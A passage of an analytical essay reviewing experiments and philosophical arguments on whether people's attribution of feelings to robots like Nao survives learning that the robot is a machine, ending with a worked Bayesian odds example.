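Van Straten and colleagues contrast their first experiment with three earlier studies in which information about the machine seemed to change little. One is the demonstration of Cog. In another, by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children saw a robot being programmed and heard how it worked, but still attributed feelings and free will to it. The children answered in group discussions, which may have influenced what they said.

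*Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes a small experiment in which 22 children aged 3 to 7 met Tega, a fluffy robot controlled by a hidden person. An experimenter introduced Tega to some of the children as a friend, saying "You two are going to play a game together". With the others, she called it "the robot" and said "You are going to play a game with it". The two groups' answers to questions about what the robot could think or feel did not differ significantly.

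This is weak evidence that telling children a robot is a machine has no effect. With about eleven children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation, and the questions allowed only yes or no. The machine introduction was also very mild: the adult called Tega "it" and avoided the word "friend", but didn't explain how Tega worked or say that it had no feelings. The adult then left the child with a robot whose movements and facial expressions looked emotional.

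Still, the children attributed feelings to Tega after the introduction. All who answered the question said that it could be happy, and 70% said it could be sad. Yet 84% knew that a person had made it. Children who think that a machine can be happy have no reason to change their minds on hearing that Tega is a machine. This may be why the Amsterdam lesson, which denied the happiness itself, had so much more effect on children's answers.

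The children's ages may also have contributed. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about the robot Nao, the voice assistant Alexa and the vacuum cleaner Roomba. Older children attributed fewer feelings and mental abilities to all three. The children who played with Tega were younger than the children in Amsterdam, and may have been readier to see feelings and harder to persuade. But age can't explain why the children in the Cog study also seemed unpersuaded, since many of them were as old as those in Amsterdam.

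Some of the children's behaviour differed, but not consistently. While looking at pictures with Tega, children who had heard it introduced as a machine spent more time looking at the robot (46% against 34%). But during Tega's last full turn in a sorting game, children who had heard it introduced as a "friend" looked at it more (49% against 20%). Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the first difference may reflect the novelty of a machine and that gaze may reveal unconscious views of the robot. However, they compared many behaviours in only 19 videos, so one or two significant differences could easily be due to chance.

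### What adults do with the same messages

The statement about cold silicon circuits, the closest counterpart for adults to the Amsterdam lesson, made Kaspar seem less able to feel. Both adults and children therefore attribute less feeling to a robot, at least in their answers, after hearing explicitly that it has none.

Kory Westlund and colleagues summarise several other experiments with robots that varied the description without asking directly about feelings. Stenzel and colleagues described a humanoid robot either as an active, intelligent agent or as a device that only followed commands. Participants who read the first description attributed more intention to the robot and responded faster in a task they shared with it, which people usually do faster with a human partner than alone. Klapper and colleagues found that people automatically imitated another agent more when they believed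 it was animate. Darling and colleagues asked people to hit a Hexbug, a small toy robot, with a mallet. People hesitated more if they had first read a story about its experiences.

Two of these three studies compare a lively description with a mechanical one, as Wallkötter and colleagues did in their online study of Nao. Without a third group that receives no description, such a comparison can't show whether the lively description raised people's view of the robot or the mechanical one lowered it.

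Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied language models instead of robots in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed American adults a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. All 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of forty mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Compared with no video, the companion video raised the ratings, but the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, did not change them.

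If people respond to robots as they do to language models, much of the difference in the earlier experiments may come from the lively descriptions, and the mechanical ones may have little effect. But people may already have thought of language models as machines before watching any video, so the machine video may have given them no new reason to lower their ratings. They might attribute more feeling to a small humanoid that looks up and waves, and a message that it is only a machine might then lower their ratings more.

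A mechanical description can even make a robot seem more human-like. Crowell and colleagues told some adults that a person was controlling a robot and others that it acted on its own. To the researchers' surprise, the first group saw the robot as more human-like and was readier to call it friendly, sensitive and caring. The researchers suggest that these participants were describing the person controlling it. The children who saw Nao's remote control anthropomorphised the robot less, so either adults and children use this information differently or the two questionnaires measured different things.

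### Which message does the work

"It has no feelings" has the best support of the messages that researchers have tried. "It is a machine" has little support, partly because the best-known test of it with children was small and mild. There is hardly any evidence about how "this is how it chooses its actions" affects the attribution of feelings. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. Its 82 participants carried out a virtual military mission with a robot that departed from the expected way of reaching a goal. The departure damaged trust when the robot's conduct was less transparent, but trust stayed stable when it was more transparent. The study was about whether people would rely on the robot, which is a separate question from whether they thought it had feelings.

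The first Amsterdam experiment can't show which message matters, because its fourteen interruptions contained all three. The experimenter called Nao a machine, said that it had no feelings, and explained that it could say only what someone had put into its computer. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little because they described the robot's machinery without denying its psychological capacities. That is plausible, but the demonstrations may have been just as important, because a child who has watched Nao fail to cope with the word "pizza" has seen for herself a reason to doubt that it understands her.

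The pizza example, however, is evidence about whether Nao understands, and only weak evidence about whether it feels. People readily believe that babies and dogs have feelings, although neither can hold a conversation. The children had only the experimenter's word, and her remark about plastic and wires, as evidence that Nao isn't happy. Denying Nao's feelings directly is therefore both effective and hard to interpret, because it gives children the answer to the question the researcher is about to ask. Researchers could test this by explaining only how Nao selects its sentences, without mentioning feelings, and then asking whether it can be sad.

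### How long the effect lasts

In the first experiment, the Amsterdam children answered questions right after their twelve minutes with Nao. Those who played with Tega answered during the same visit, and the adults who read about silicon circuits answered soon after reading. These results show what people say soon after getting the message, not what they would say a few days later.

Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 participants nine months after their first, and again found that the companion video raised people's ratings. This shows that the result can be repeated, but it provides no evidence that a single viewing still has an effect nine months later, because the participants watched the videos during the second study.

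At the end of the first Amsterdam experiment, the children could report very accurately which topics the experimenter had talked about, so they probably also remembered her saying that Nao couldn't think for itself. If they met Nao again a week later, with nobody there to interrupt, their answers would better show whether they had changed their minds or only remembered what she said.

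## Why the impression can outlast the knowledge

Suppose an adult, Marta, has been talking with Nao for ten minutes when it begs her not to switch it off. A technician opens its back panel and shows her the battery and circuit boards. Nao keeps running and begs again. Marta says it is a machine and can't be afraid, but she still waits several seconds before switching it off.

People in the switch-off experiment sometimes left Nao on because they were surprised or curious. If neither explains Marta's pause, four main explanations remain. Nao's eyes and voice may give her the impression that it is afraid, and her knowledge can't remove that impression. She may be polite out of habit. She may be responding to Nao as a character, as she would to a puppet. Or she may have grown fond of it and want to keep it. What opening the panel should change depends on which explanation is right. Researchers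 have mostly tested these explanations on people who never saw inside a robot, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of seeing the machinery.

### An impression that reflection can't remove

According to *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011), by the philosophers Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Rob Goldberg and Shaun Nichols, a few simple features, such as eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour, automatically dispose people to attribute conscious states to a thing. These features make the thing seem to react to its surroundings and cause its own movements. A frog has this kind of agency, which is much weaker than the capacity to plan and control oneself.

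Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014), in *You, Robot*, argue that people judge robots with the same two processes they use for other things. The "low road" is fast and automatic, and responds to simple features. The "high road" is slow and deliberate, and can draw on anything the person knows. The high road can stop someone from saying that a robot is afraid, but the low road keeps producing the impression that it is. Similarly, two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal.

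On this account, opening the panel changes little for Marta. She already knew that Nao was a machine, and it still faces her and answers at the right moment. Seeing the circuit boards should therefore affect her considered answers more than her first reactions. Covering Nao's face should affect her first reactions more than opening the panel does, especially if people assume that there is a mind wherever they see directed attention. PsyPost mentions this idea in its report on robots with and without eyes.

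In *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, Fiala, Arico and Nichols use the same two processes to help explain why physical explanations of consciousness seem to leave something out. That may be why Marta never quite combines her two views of Nao, which seems afraid from the front and seems to be only wiring from the back.

*The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg, 2013) describes the main evidence, which comes from a test under time pressure. Participants had two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairs of a thing and a property, such as an insect and "feels pain". They attributed happiness, anger or pain to insects in 70% of trials, to plants in 10%, and to vehicles and moving natural objects in 6%. They took longer to deny these feelings to insects than to vehicles or moving natural objects.

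The two-process account predicts the delay, because people have to overrule an inclination before they can say no. But they may just have been less sure about insects, since it is harder to decide whether a wasp feels pain than whether a lorry is happy, even without a time limit. The test's eight categories did not include robots, and participants read words, so they had no eyes or movements to react to.

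Robots seem to be a counterexample to this account. Jimmy, the simple robot in Sytsma and Machery's experiments, moves about and follows instructions, yet people tended to deny that it felt pain, even in a later study that gave it a face with changing expressions on a monitor. Fiala and colleagues reply that respondents had time to reflect, so the high road blocked the impression. This is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because the low road can explain why someone attributes pain to a robot and the high road can explain why someone doesn't. Testing the account requires independent evidence of which process produced the answer.

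Fiala and colleagues also expected reflection to make people deny robots mental states in general. In one of their studies, respondents read about either a robot called Jimmy or a human called Timmy picking out a box by its colour, then chose from a list of statements. "Jimmy saw green" was chosen by 7 of 25 respondents, and the matching statement about Timmy by 16 of 28. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, suspected a problem with the list, since only half of the respondents agreed that Timmy had detected green. He ran four studies, revising the wording and order of the statements and finally removing the one about detecting. The share of people who said that Jimmy saw rose from 42% in the first study to about 69% in the last (inferred from the published test statistic).

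So people who reflect still seem willing to say that a robot sees. As Sytsma points out, the cultural cliché is that robots can't feel pain or emotion, which gives people no reason to deny them sight. Marta might look at the circuit boards and sincerely deny that Nao is afraid, but still think that it sees her.

Sytsma and Machery also looked for signs that reflection changes people's answers. They used a three-question test to measure how readily participants override a first answer, and found no correlation between the scores and whether participants said that Jimmy saw blue. This check covered only seeing, so it leaves open whether reflection makes people deny that robots feel pain, as the two-process account requires.

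Adleberg thinks that knowing about the machinery may prevent the impression, not just overrule it, particularly if people learn about the mechanism first. She argues that people are unlikely to see something as an agent while they understand it as a mechanism. She cites a study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which readers attributed less free will and moral responsibility to characters when the story explained their behaviour by neuroscience instead of by thoughts and plans. She also cites brain scans by Anthony Jack and colleagues, in which one network of brain areas was more active and another less active when participants reasoned about people's minds, and the reverse was true when they reasoned about physical mechanisms.

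If Adleberg is right, Marta's impression should fade while she is tracing the wires, and it may return when Nao speaks. A questionnaire given only at the end of the session would not record these changes. But Nahmias's readers judged free will and responsibility, and a character can feel pain without having either. The people in the scanner reasoned about different things in the two kinds of task, so the scans don't show what happens when someone thinks about one robot in both ways. Eugene, who learned how Kismet worked before he met it, is a counterexample, though he is only one child.

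Beliefs may also affect the fast process itself. Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues note in *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* that earlier research found people interpret an agent's gaze differently if they perceive the agent as sentient. A look from Nao might then mean less to Marta once she had seen the circuit boards, even before she had time to reflect. That would count against any version of the two-process account in which people's knowledge has no effect on the fast process.

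### A habit of politeness

A simpler possibility is that Marta sees no fear in Nao and pauses out of a lifelong habit of pausing when somebody says "please don't". Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, discuss the best-known version of this idea, the "media equation" that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed in 1996. According to this theory, people automatically and unconsciously apply the social rules they use with each other to computers and other interactive devices. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people do this while denying it.

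In a 1997 experiment by Nass, Moon and Green, a computer taught people a set of facts, speaking to half of them in a male voice and to the rest in a female one. People who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse. They presumably didn't believe the computer was a man or a woman, so it seems that people can apply a social stereotype to a machine without holding the belief that would justify it.

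If Marta pauses out of habit, opening the panel should hardly affect this, because the pause never depended on thinking that Nao had feelings. She also shouldn't have to overrule a lingering impression that Nao is afraid. Habit could therefore explain why she pauses, but it would be a poor explanation if she also winced or felt sorry for Nao.

Clark and Fischer object that people's responses to robots vary too much to be automatic. In one study, 97% of participants returned a robot's greeting and offer of a handshake. Only 78% of people returned a greeting from Smooth, a robot that approached them in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40% returned one from a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. About half of the people who typed messages to a robot receptionist began with a greeting, and they were more polite than the others in the rest of the conversation.

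These figures rule out the claim that everybody responds socially to robots all the time. They are weaker evidence against a habit of responding socially, since people also ignore strangers who greet them in lobbies, and Clark and Fischer give no figures for human greeters for comparison. The 97% also comes from children and teenagers, who may have been more willing to join in.

Habit doesn't explain as easily why people stop being polite to a robot. When Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!", a woman Clark and Fischer call Beth raised her glass and answered in English. She then began talking to her companions in Danish, which the robot hadn't used. Clark and Fischer point out that this would be very impolite in front of a person. A habit of politeness would explain the toast, but it should also have made Beth hesitate to exclude the robot a moment later.

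### A character, as with a puppet

Clark and Fischer think Beth was playing along. On their view, people treat a social robot as a *depiction* of somebody, like a statue or a puppet. A visitor to Florence can point at Michelangelo's *David* and talk about Carrara marble, a famous statue, or a young man preparing to fight Goliath. Nao can likewise be seen as a device with a battery, a figure that moves and speaks, or a character who is afraid of being switched off. People can move quickly between these ways of seeing it and usually know which one they are using.

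If this is right, Marta isn't mistaken. She feels for the character while knowing that the device feels nothing. Clark and Fischer compare this to watching a film. When 150 female students watched a five-minute clip from *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother speaks at her daughter's funeral, about 20% cried. They were sad for the mother in the story, not for the actress.

Opening the panel should then make little difference, because Marta learns more about the device but nothing new about the character. It might break her concentration, as seeing the puppeteer's arm can at a puppet show, but she could pick up the story again as soon as Nao spoke.

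Clark and Fischer cite a study by Kahn and colleagues in which 90 children and teenagers spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% must have said both. Clark and Fischer explain that "Robovie" can refer to the character, which has feelings, or to the device, which can be sold. They make a similar point about owners of the robot dog Aibo, who wrote in an online forum that it got angry or sad. Three quarters of the owners' posts also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

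The Robovie answers have a simpler explanation, though. Children may have thought of Robovie as something like a pet. A dog has feelings and its owner can sell it, so these children could have said yes to both questions and been talking about the same thing each time. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% wouldn't commit either way, and some called it "in between". That fits the suggestion of Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in a commentary on Clark and Fischer's paper, that people may see robots as real social agents, but with more limited capacities and moral rights than humans.

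The depiction account also explains Marta's hesitation less easily than her pity. Theatregoers don't run onto the stage to save a character, and Clark and Fischer say that someone who saw a forklift truck hit a robot would contact its owner about the damage, not call an ambulance. So it isn't obvious why Marta should hesitate to press a button on a device. Perhaps she hesitates because, unlike a theatregoer, she has a part in the story. Pressing the button would make her the person who ignored a frightened character, and she may dislike playing that part even in a game.

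A more general problem is that the account can fit almost any answer. On this account, Marta must mean the character if she says that Nao is afraid and the device if she says that it isn't. But some people may sincerely believe that the machine in front of them is afraid, and they are making a claim about the device. Children are particularly likely to blur the two. According to Clark and Fischer, children don't distinguish fictional worlds in an adult-like way until they are seven or older, and it is an open question what they understand about robots at each age. Adults also plead with cars that won't start, though nobody designed the cars to portray characters, so at least some of this behaviour needs another explanation.

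### A relationship worth protecting

People may also keep an impression because they would lose something by giving it up. Turkle (2007) partly explains the children's reaction to Cog this way in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*. She writes that within minutes of seeing how the robot worked, the children were competing for its attention again, and that "desire bridged the distance" between the program and the sentient being they experienced.

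Someone who has cared for a robot and feels that it cares about her has a reason to discount or avoid thinking about evidence that it feels nothing. In the three-factor theory, the wish for company leads people to attribute human characteristics in the first place. Here the same wish would protect an attribution they have already made.

Turkle's best example is a study of thirty schoolchildren who took home Furbies, toys that seem to learn English from their owners. Most grew attached to them. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". This shows how much they valued a particular Furby, but it is weaker evidence that they thought it had feelings. A child may also refuse a new copy of a favourite blanket without thinking the old one would be hurt.

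Some of the adults Turkle describes valued robots for company without seeming to be deceived. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in a nursing home, kept a robot baby doll in his room and wished it were smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. He said a robot wouldn't criticise him. A graduate student told Turkle that she would exchange her boyfriend for a sophisticated robot if it behaved in a caring way, and would be happy to "produce the illusion" that somebody was with her. Someone who knowingly wants an illusion, as she did, could go on treating a robot as a companion after seeing inside it, because she would have no false belief to correct.

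The Cog study can't separate this explanation from the two-process one. Turkle also writes that robots push people's "Darwinian buttons" by making eye contact and tracking their movements. Much the same cues trigger the fast process, and Cog was still turning towards the children after the demonstration. The children may have gone back to it because they wanted its affection, because it looked at them, or both.

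If people are protecting a relationship with a robot, then the more they value that relationship, the less seeing the machinery should change their minds. Marta has known Nao for ten minutes and has little to lose, so this is a weak explanation of her pause. It would be more plausible for someone who had lived with Nao for a year. Turkle's evidence comes mainly from observations and interviews, many with children, and no experiment appears to have varied how much adults valued a robot before showing them its insides. Comparing fond owners with indifferent ones wouldn't be enough to test the explanation, because seeing feelings in a robot may be what makes people fond of it.

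### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Marta could pause for several of these reasons at once. A valued relationship is the least likely reason in a short laboratory session, and habit alone doesn't explain the pity that many people report. It is harder to tell whether people can't get rid of the impression that the robot has feelings or are knowingly responding to a character. Marta's experience conflicts with what she knows only in the first case.

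The table shows what each explanation predicts after people have seen inside Nao. The depiction account's predictions are the least certain because Clark and Fischer hold that some of the processes involved are automatic and others are not.

| Explanation | Distracted while deciding | Asked separately about the character and the device | An identical Nao takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes | More likely to say that Nao is afraid | Slow to deny that the device is afraid | Hesitates as much as before |
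| Social habit | Hesitates as much, but no likelier to say that Nao is afraid | Quickly denies that the device is afraid | Hesitates as much as before |
| Depiction | Perhaps less absorbed in the story | Says that the character is afraid and the device isn't | Depends on whether it plays the same character |
| Valued relationship | Less able to explain the evidence away | Looks for reasons why the device might be afraid after all | Hesitates less |

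Distraction can help test the two-process account because it interferes with reflection. A researcher could have people keep a seven-digit number in mind while they decide whether Nao is afraid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of undistracted people say yes if they haven't seen inside the robot and 15% if they have. Among distracted people, the figures are 45% and 40%. Seeing inside the robot then lowers the share by 25 percentage points among undistracted people but by only 5 among distracted people. The two-process account predicts this pattern because it holds that knowing about the machinery changes people's answers mainly through reflection.

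The distraction would have to start after people had looked inside Nao, or they might not take in what they saw. The researcher should also check that they remember it. Detecting a 20-point difference between the two effects with 80% probability would take about 170 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 700 in all, far more than take part in most experiments with a robot in the room.

Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2018), in *Model of Dual Anthropomorphism*, distinguished fast, implicit anthropomorphism from reflective, explicit anthropomorphism. They used a related design, varying how motivated people were to reflect and how emotional a robot was, but did not show participants the robot's inner workings. Opening the robot for half of the participants would test whether the attribution survives seeing the machinery.

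Response times could also help, if researchers avoid the problem with the insects. Before and after opening the panel, they could ask the same people whether Nao is afraid, along with equally difficult questions that have nothing to do with minds. If people became surer that Nao wasn't afraid but still took unusually long to say so, they would probably be overruling an impression. If they answered quickly but still hesitated over the button, the hesitation would more likely come from habit or playing along.

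To test the depiction account, researchers would have to ask separately whether the character in the conversation was afraid and whether the machine on the table can feel fear, instead of asking about "Nao". A confident yes to the first question and no to the second would fit Clark and Fischer's account well. But the questions might also lead people to draw a distinction they hadn't made at the time. Rueben (2023), another commentator on their paper, argues that people may find it difficult or impossible to report that they are treating a robot as a depiction, so their answers could be incomplete or wrong.

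Watching what people do avoids that problem, but their behaviour can be ambiguous. Friedman and Tasimi argue that robots are especially difficult for testing the depiction account. One reason may be that the character and the device are in the same place and stop at the same moment. When a character is hurt in a play, nobody calls an ambulance for the actor, so a researcher can see that the audience distinguishes the two. If Marta puts a hand on Nao's shoulder, she could be comforting either the character or what she takes to be a frightened machine.

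The effect of a valued relationship is easier to isolate. A technician could openly replace Nao with an identical robot that makes the same plea. Because the eyes, voice, timing and rules of politeness would all be the same, a shorter pause would suggest that Marta had cared about the old robot. The test would work best with people who had lived with a robot for months. Half of them should keep their own robot, so that the researcher could separate the effect of the replacement from that of hearing the plea again.

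## Whether seeing the machinery is a reason to withdraw the attribution

Should seeing Nao's circuit boards make Marta think Nao is less likely to be afraid? This is a separate question from what makes her pause, and philosophers have argued about versions of it for three centuries. The answer depends on exactly what she has learned.

### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, sense and have perceptions. He enlarges it, keeping the same proportions, until we can walk into it as we would into a mill. Inside we find only "parts that push one another", and nothing that would explain a perception. He concludes that we should look for perception in a "simple substance", meaning something without parts, such as a soul, and not in a machine.

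Scholars disagree about how the argument is meant to work. Lodge (2014) surveys three earlier interpretations and adds a new one. Duncan writes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that some readers think the argument depends on the claim that shapes and motions can't explain perception, and others on the unity of experience. On the second reading, when Marta sees Nao's face and hears its voice, the seeing and hearing belong to a single experience, whereas a machine is many things side by side.

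If Leibniz's argument is about explanation, one objection is that a visitor may not understand what she is looking at. Someone walking through an enlarged pocket calculator would see switches and no sums, yet the calculator adds. Defenders of Leibniz can reply that an engineer could explain how the switches add, but that no description of moving parts would explain why it feels like something to be the machine, a claim philosophers still dispute.

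Marta's question is easier, because Leibniz begins by supposing that the machine perceives. His visitor still finds only parts inside, so finding only parts can't show that a machine has no perceptions. Likewise, Marta would have seen the same circuit boards whether or not Nao was afraid.

The usual reply to Leibniz is that the same is true of a brain. Someone who walked into an enlarged human brain would find cells and chemicals, but no fear. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, makes a similar reply to people who deny that machines can understand anything. A neuron also works mechanically, firing only when the stimulation it receives passes a threshold, so if working mechanically rules out understanding in robots, it rules it out in humans too. Leibniz could accept the comparison, since he didn't think the machinery of the human body perceives either, but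 then the mill gives Marta no reason to treat Nao differently from the technician.

The counter-reply is that we know brains are linked to feeling, but we don't know this about motors. Each of us knows it from our own case, and an anaesthetic that acts on the brain stops pain. Hamilton quotes the philosopher John Searle's view that human mental phenomena depend on "actual physical–chemical properties of actual human brains". This evidence is a good reason to be more doubtful about a robot than about a person or a dog. It doesn't show that a robot can't feel, because other things besides brains might also produce feeling. It also gives Marta no new reason for doubt when the panel comes off, because she already knew that Nao had no brain.

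Inspecting a robot's design can even support part of an attribution. Hamilton examined how Kismet works and concluded that it can have emotions, because it evaluates events by its needs and goals and acts accordingly. He also concluded that it lacks subjective feelings.

### Ziff's robots and Putnam's reply

The American philosopher Paul Ziff thought we could rule out feelings in a robot without looking inside it. In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), he argued that robots are mechanisms, not organisms, and that only living creatures can literally have feelings. He held that a robot can't die, though it can break down. His claim was about the meanings of words, so he thought "the robot feels tired" contradicts itself. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, points out that the argument doesn't depend on the technology of Ziff's day.

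Ziff also argued that what a robot does depends on the whim of its maker. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (Long, 2010) defends him with the example of a robot that acts tired after lifting a feather. If a programmer could as easily have made it groan at a feather as at a piano, the groan is evidence of the programmer's choices and reveals very little about the robot. This second argument is more useful to Marta because it concerns how far she can trust Nao's behaviour as evidence. She can accept it without agreeing that a feeling robot is a contradiction.

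In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) answers a version of the first argument that Ziff had used in conversation. Ziff imagines something in the garden that looks and grows like a flower but has gears, wheels and miniature furnaces inside. We would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concludes that structure decides whether something is alive, and that since only living things are conscious, a robot is not conscious however it behaves.

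Putnam replies that plants are a poor guide because they hardly behave at all. We naturally judge them by their structure, but with something that looks and acts like an animal, how its behaviour is organised should count for much more. He also imagines two androids with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. Ziff's rule could oblige us to call the first conscious and the second a mere machine, but Putnam doesn't believe the word "alive" requires this. He adds that if a robot with feelings were a contradiction, like a married bachelor, we couldn't imagine a robot in love, yet readers of science fiction do so easily.

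The last point is weaker than it looks. Long distinguishes pretending that a thing has feelings, as children do with dolls, from coherently conceiving that it does. Still, Putnam only needs to show that Ziff's conclusion doesn't follow from the meanings of words, and the example of the two androids shows this fairly well.

Putnam also discusses the argument that a robot only "plays" behaviour the way a gramophone record plays music, so that when we laugh at its joke we are appreciating its programmer's wit. He agrees that a robot that had only a library of prepared routines would be uninteresting. But a robot that learned the way a child does could invent a joke its programmer had never thought of. And if we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we say, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious.

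Putnam's robot, Oscar, obeys the same psychological laws as a human being, whereas Nao, with its scripted plea, is much closer to the gramophone. Yet even for Oscar, Putnam concludes that the question of consciousness "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat such robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and until we do, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam would prefer to call Oscar conscious, because discriminating between soft and hard bodies seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

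Many people will find this hard to accept about pain. If Oscar screams, it seems that Oscar either feels pain or doesn't, whatever we decide to call it. Putnam replies that we think so because we can imagine being Oscar, but that imagining something doesn't guarantee that there is a fact about it.

### Edward and Henrietta

Long also discusses a case very like Marta's, from the philosopher Oswald Hanfling. Edward has lived among us for years and is a respected colleague. One day he reveals that he is artificial. Hanfling thinks that we wouldn't take back everything we had said about his feelings, and that we would be right not to, because we never based our treatment of other people on evidence about their insides.

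Long suggests that we would keep believing in Edward's feelings only because we didn't yet believe he wasn't alive. If he showed how easily his inorganic structure comes apart, we might well withdraw some of our sympathy. Long may be right about how we would react, but whether we should react that way depends on whether feeling requires life.

Long argues that seeing the machinery is a reason to withdraw the attribution. He thinks behaviour expresses a feeling only if it comes from the creature's own needs and interests, and that only living things have these. Being afraid of a dog involves more than screaming and running, because a frightened animal has something to lose. A maker can have a robot run from a dog and stay still for cleaning, but Long doubts that the robot could care about the difference.

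William Lycan's story of Henrietta challenges this view. A virus is destroying her nervous system, and surgeons replace her neurons with tiny devices that do the same jobs until no living nerve tissue is left. Throughout, she says her experiences are as vivid as ever. Lycan asks at which operation her feelings are supposed to have stopped. Long replies that she might still count as a living creature if the rest of her body were organic, but that once everything had been replaced, her words would express needs that no longer applied to her. Feeling could also fade gradually, so the lack of a clear line doesn't refute him. But his view has a serious drawback, because it implies that her reports become false even though her behaviour hasn't changed.

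### The Mark III Beast

*The Soul of the Mark III Beast*, a chapter of Terrel Miedaner's novel *The Soul of Anna Klane* (1977), appeals to the reader's feelings. A woman called Dirksen can't accept that living things are complicated machines. Her host, Hunt, gives her a hammer and invites her to kill a small metal robot that feeds on electricity from wall sockets. It dodges her, making "a shrill noise like a cry of fright". When she damages it, it leaks blood-red lubricant and whimpers like a baby. She drops the hammer, and Hunt destroys the robot.

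Dirksen knows from the start that the Beast is a machine, but she is still reluctant to kill it. Readers who share her reluctance learn that flight, crying and red liquid can make them reluctant to kill something even when they don't believe it is alive. That is a fair challenge to anyone whose only reason for believing that animals feel is that hurting them seems terrible.

The story can't establish that the Beast feels. A designer could add the cry and the colour of the lubricant to a machine that felt nothing, and both would move the reader just as much. It also doesn't show that an animal cries without feeling, since no engineer gave the animal its cry to impress us. Miedaner chose how Dirksen would react, so her reaction isn't evidence of how people behave. The experiments on empathy are a much better source for that.

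Miedaner's wording also influences how readers respond. Calling the noise "a cry of fright" attributes fear to the robot, while "a high-pitched tone" would only describe the sound. In the 1988 film *Victim of the Brain*, which dramatises the scene, music plays while the robot cries and the camera moves over the wreckage of earlier robots. A reader or viewer who feels sorry for the Beast may be responding to Miedaner or the director as much as to the machine.

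### A worked example in odds

Numbers make it easier to see how much each disclosure should matter. All of those that follow are invented.

Suppose that before Nao pleads, Marta thinks there is a 1% chance that it can feel. In odds, that is 1 to 99. Suppose also that a robot that feels would be five times likelier to show such distress than one that doesn't, for example 50% against 10%. The rule for updating odds is to multiply them by this ratio:

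1 to 99, multiplied by 5, gives 5 to 99

5 ÷ (5 + 99) ≈ 4.8%

The plea has made it almost five times as likely that Nao has feelings, though this is still improbable. The technician then opens the panel. Marta already knew that Nao was a robot, so she was certain to find something like motors and circuits whether or not it had feelings. The likelihood ratio for this evidence is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 4.8%.

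Then she learns that an operator pressed a button to make Nao plead. The button would have made Nao plead whether or not it felt anything. The likelihood ratio for the plea is therefore 1 instead of 5, and her odds return to 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. They don't fall to zero, because the button press explains the plea without showing that Nao feels nothing.

The example depends on several assumptions:

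- There is a fact about whether Nao feels. If Putnam is right and this is a matter for decision, the percentages measure nothing.
- The starting 1% already takes into account everything Marta knows about robots, including that they contain motors. Lowering the figure again when she sees them would count the same fact twice.
- Distress really is five times likelier in a robot that feels. Nobody has a sample of feeling robots from which to estimate this, and five is probably generous, since manufacturers have reasons to build expressive robots that feel nothing.
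- The operator didn't press the button because of something inside Nao that might itself be a sign of feeling.

A view that ties feeling to biology lowers the starting figure. Suppose Marta is 90% sure that only living things can feel, and gives Nao a 1% chance of feeling if she is wrong. Her starting figure is then 0.1%. Someone who thinks the right organisation is enough for feeling might start much higher, say at 20%, although that would be hard to defend for a robot as simple as Nao.

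| Starting view | Before the plea | After the plea | After seeing the motors | After learning of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that only living things feel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% sure of it | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| The original example | 1% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1% |
| The right organisation is enough | 20% | 56% | 56% | 20% |

People with these views could disagree about whether Nao is afraid and still agree that seeing the motors is no reason to change their estimates, while learning that an operator controls the robot is a reason to lower them. The exception is someone who is certain that robots have no feelings, as Ziff was. No behaviour could raise that person's estimate, so learning about the operator could not lower it.

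### When opening the robot does matter

Seeing the motors is a reason to withdraw the attribution for someone who didn't know she was looking at a robot. A viewer of IRON might have thought it equally likely to be a robot or a woman in a suit. If he was certain that a woman would have feelings and gave a robot a 1% chance of having them, he would have put the chance that IRON had feelings at about 50%. Once the opened leg convinced him that it was a robot, he should have lowered that to 1%. On Long's view, Edward's colleagues would have even more of their attribution to withdraw.

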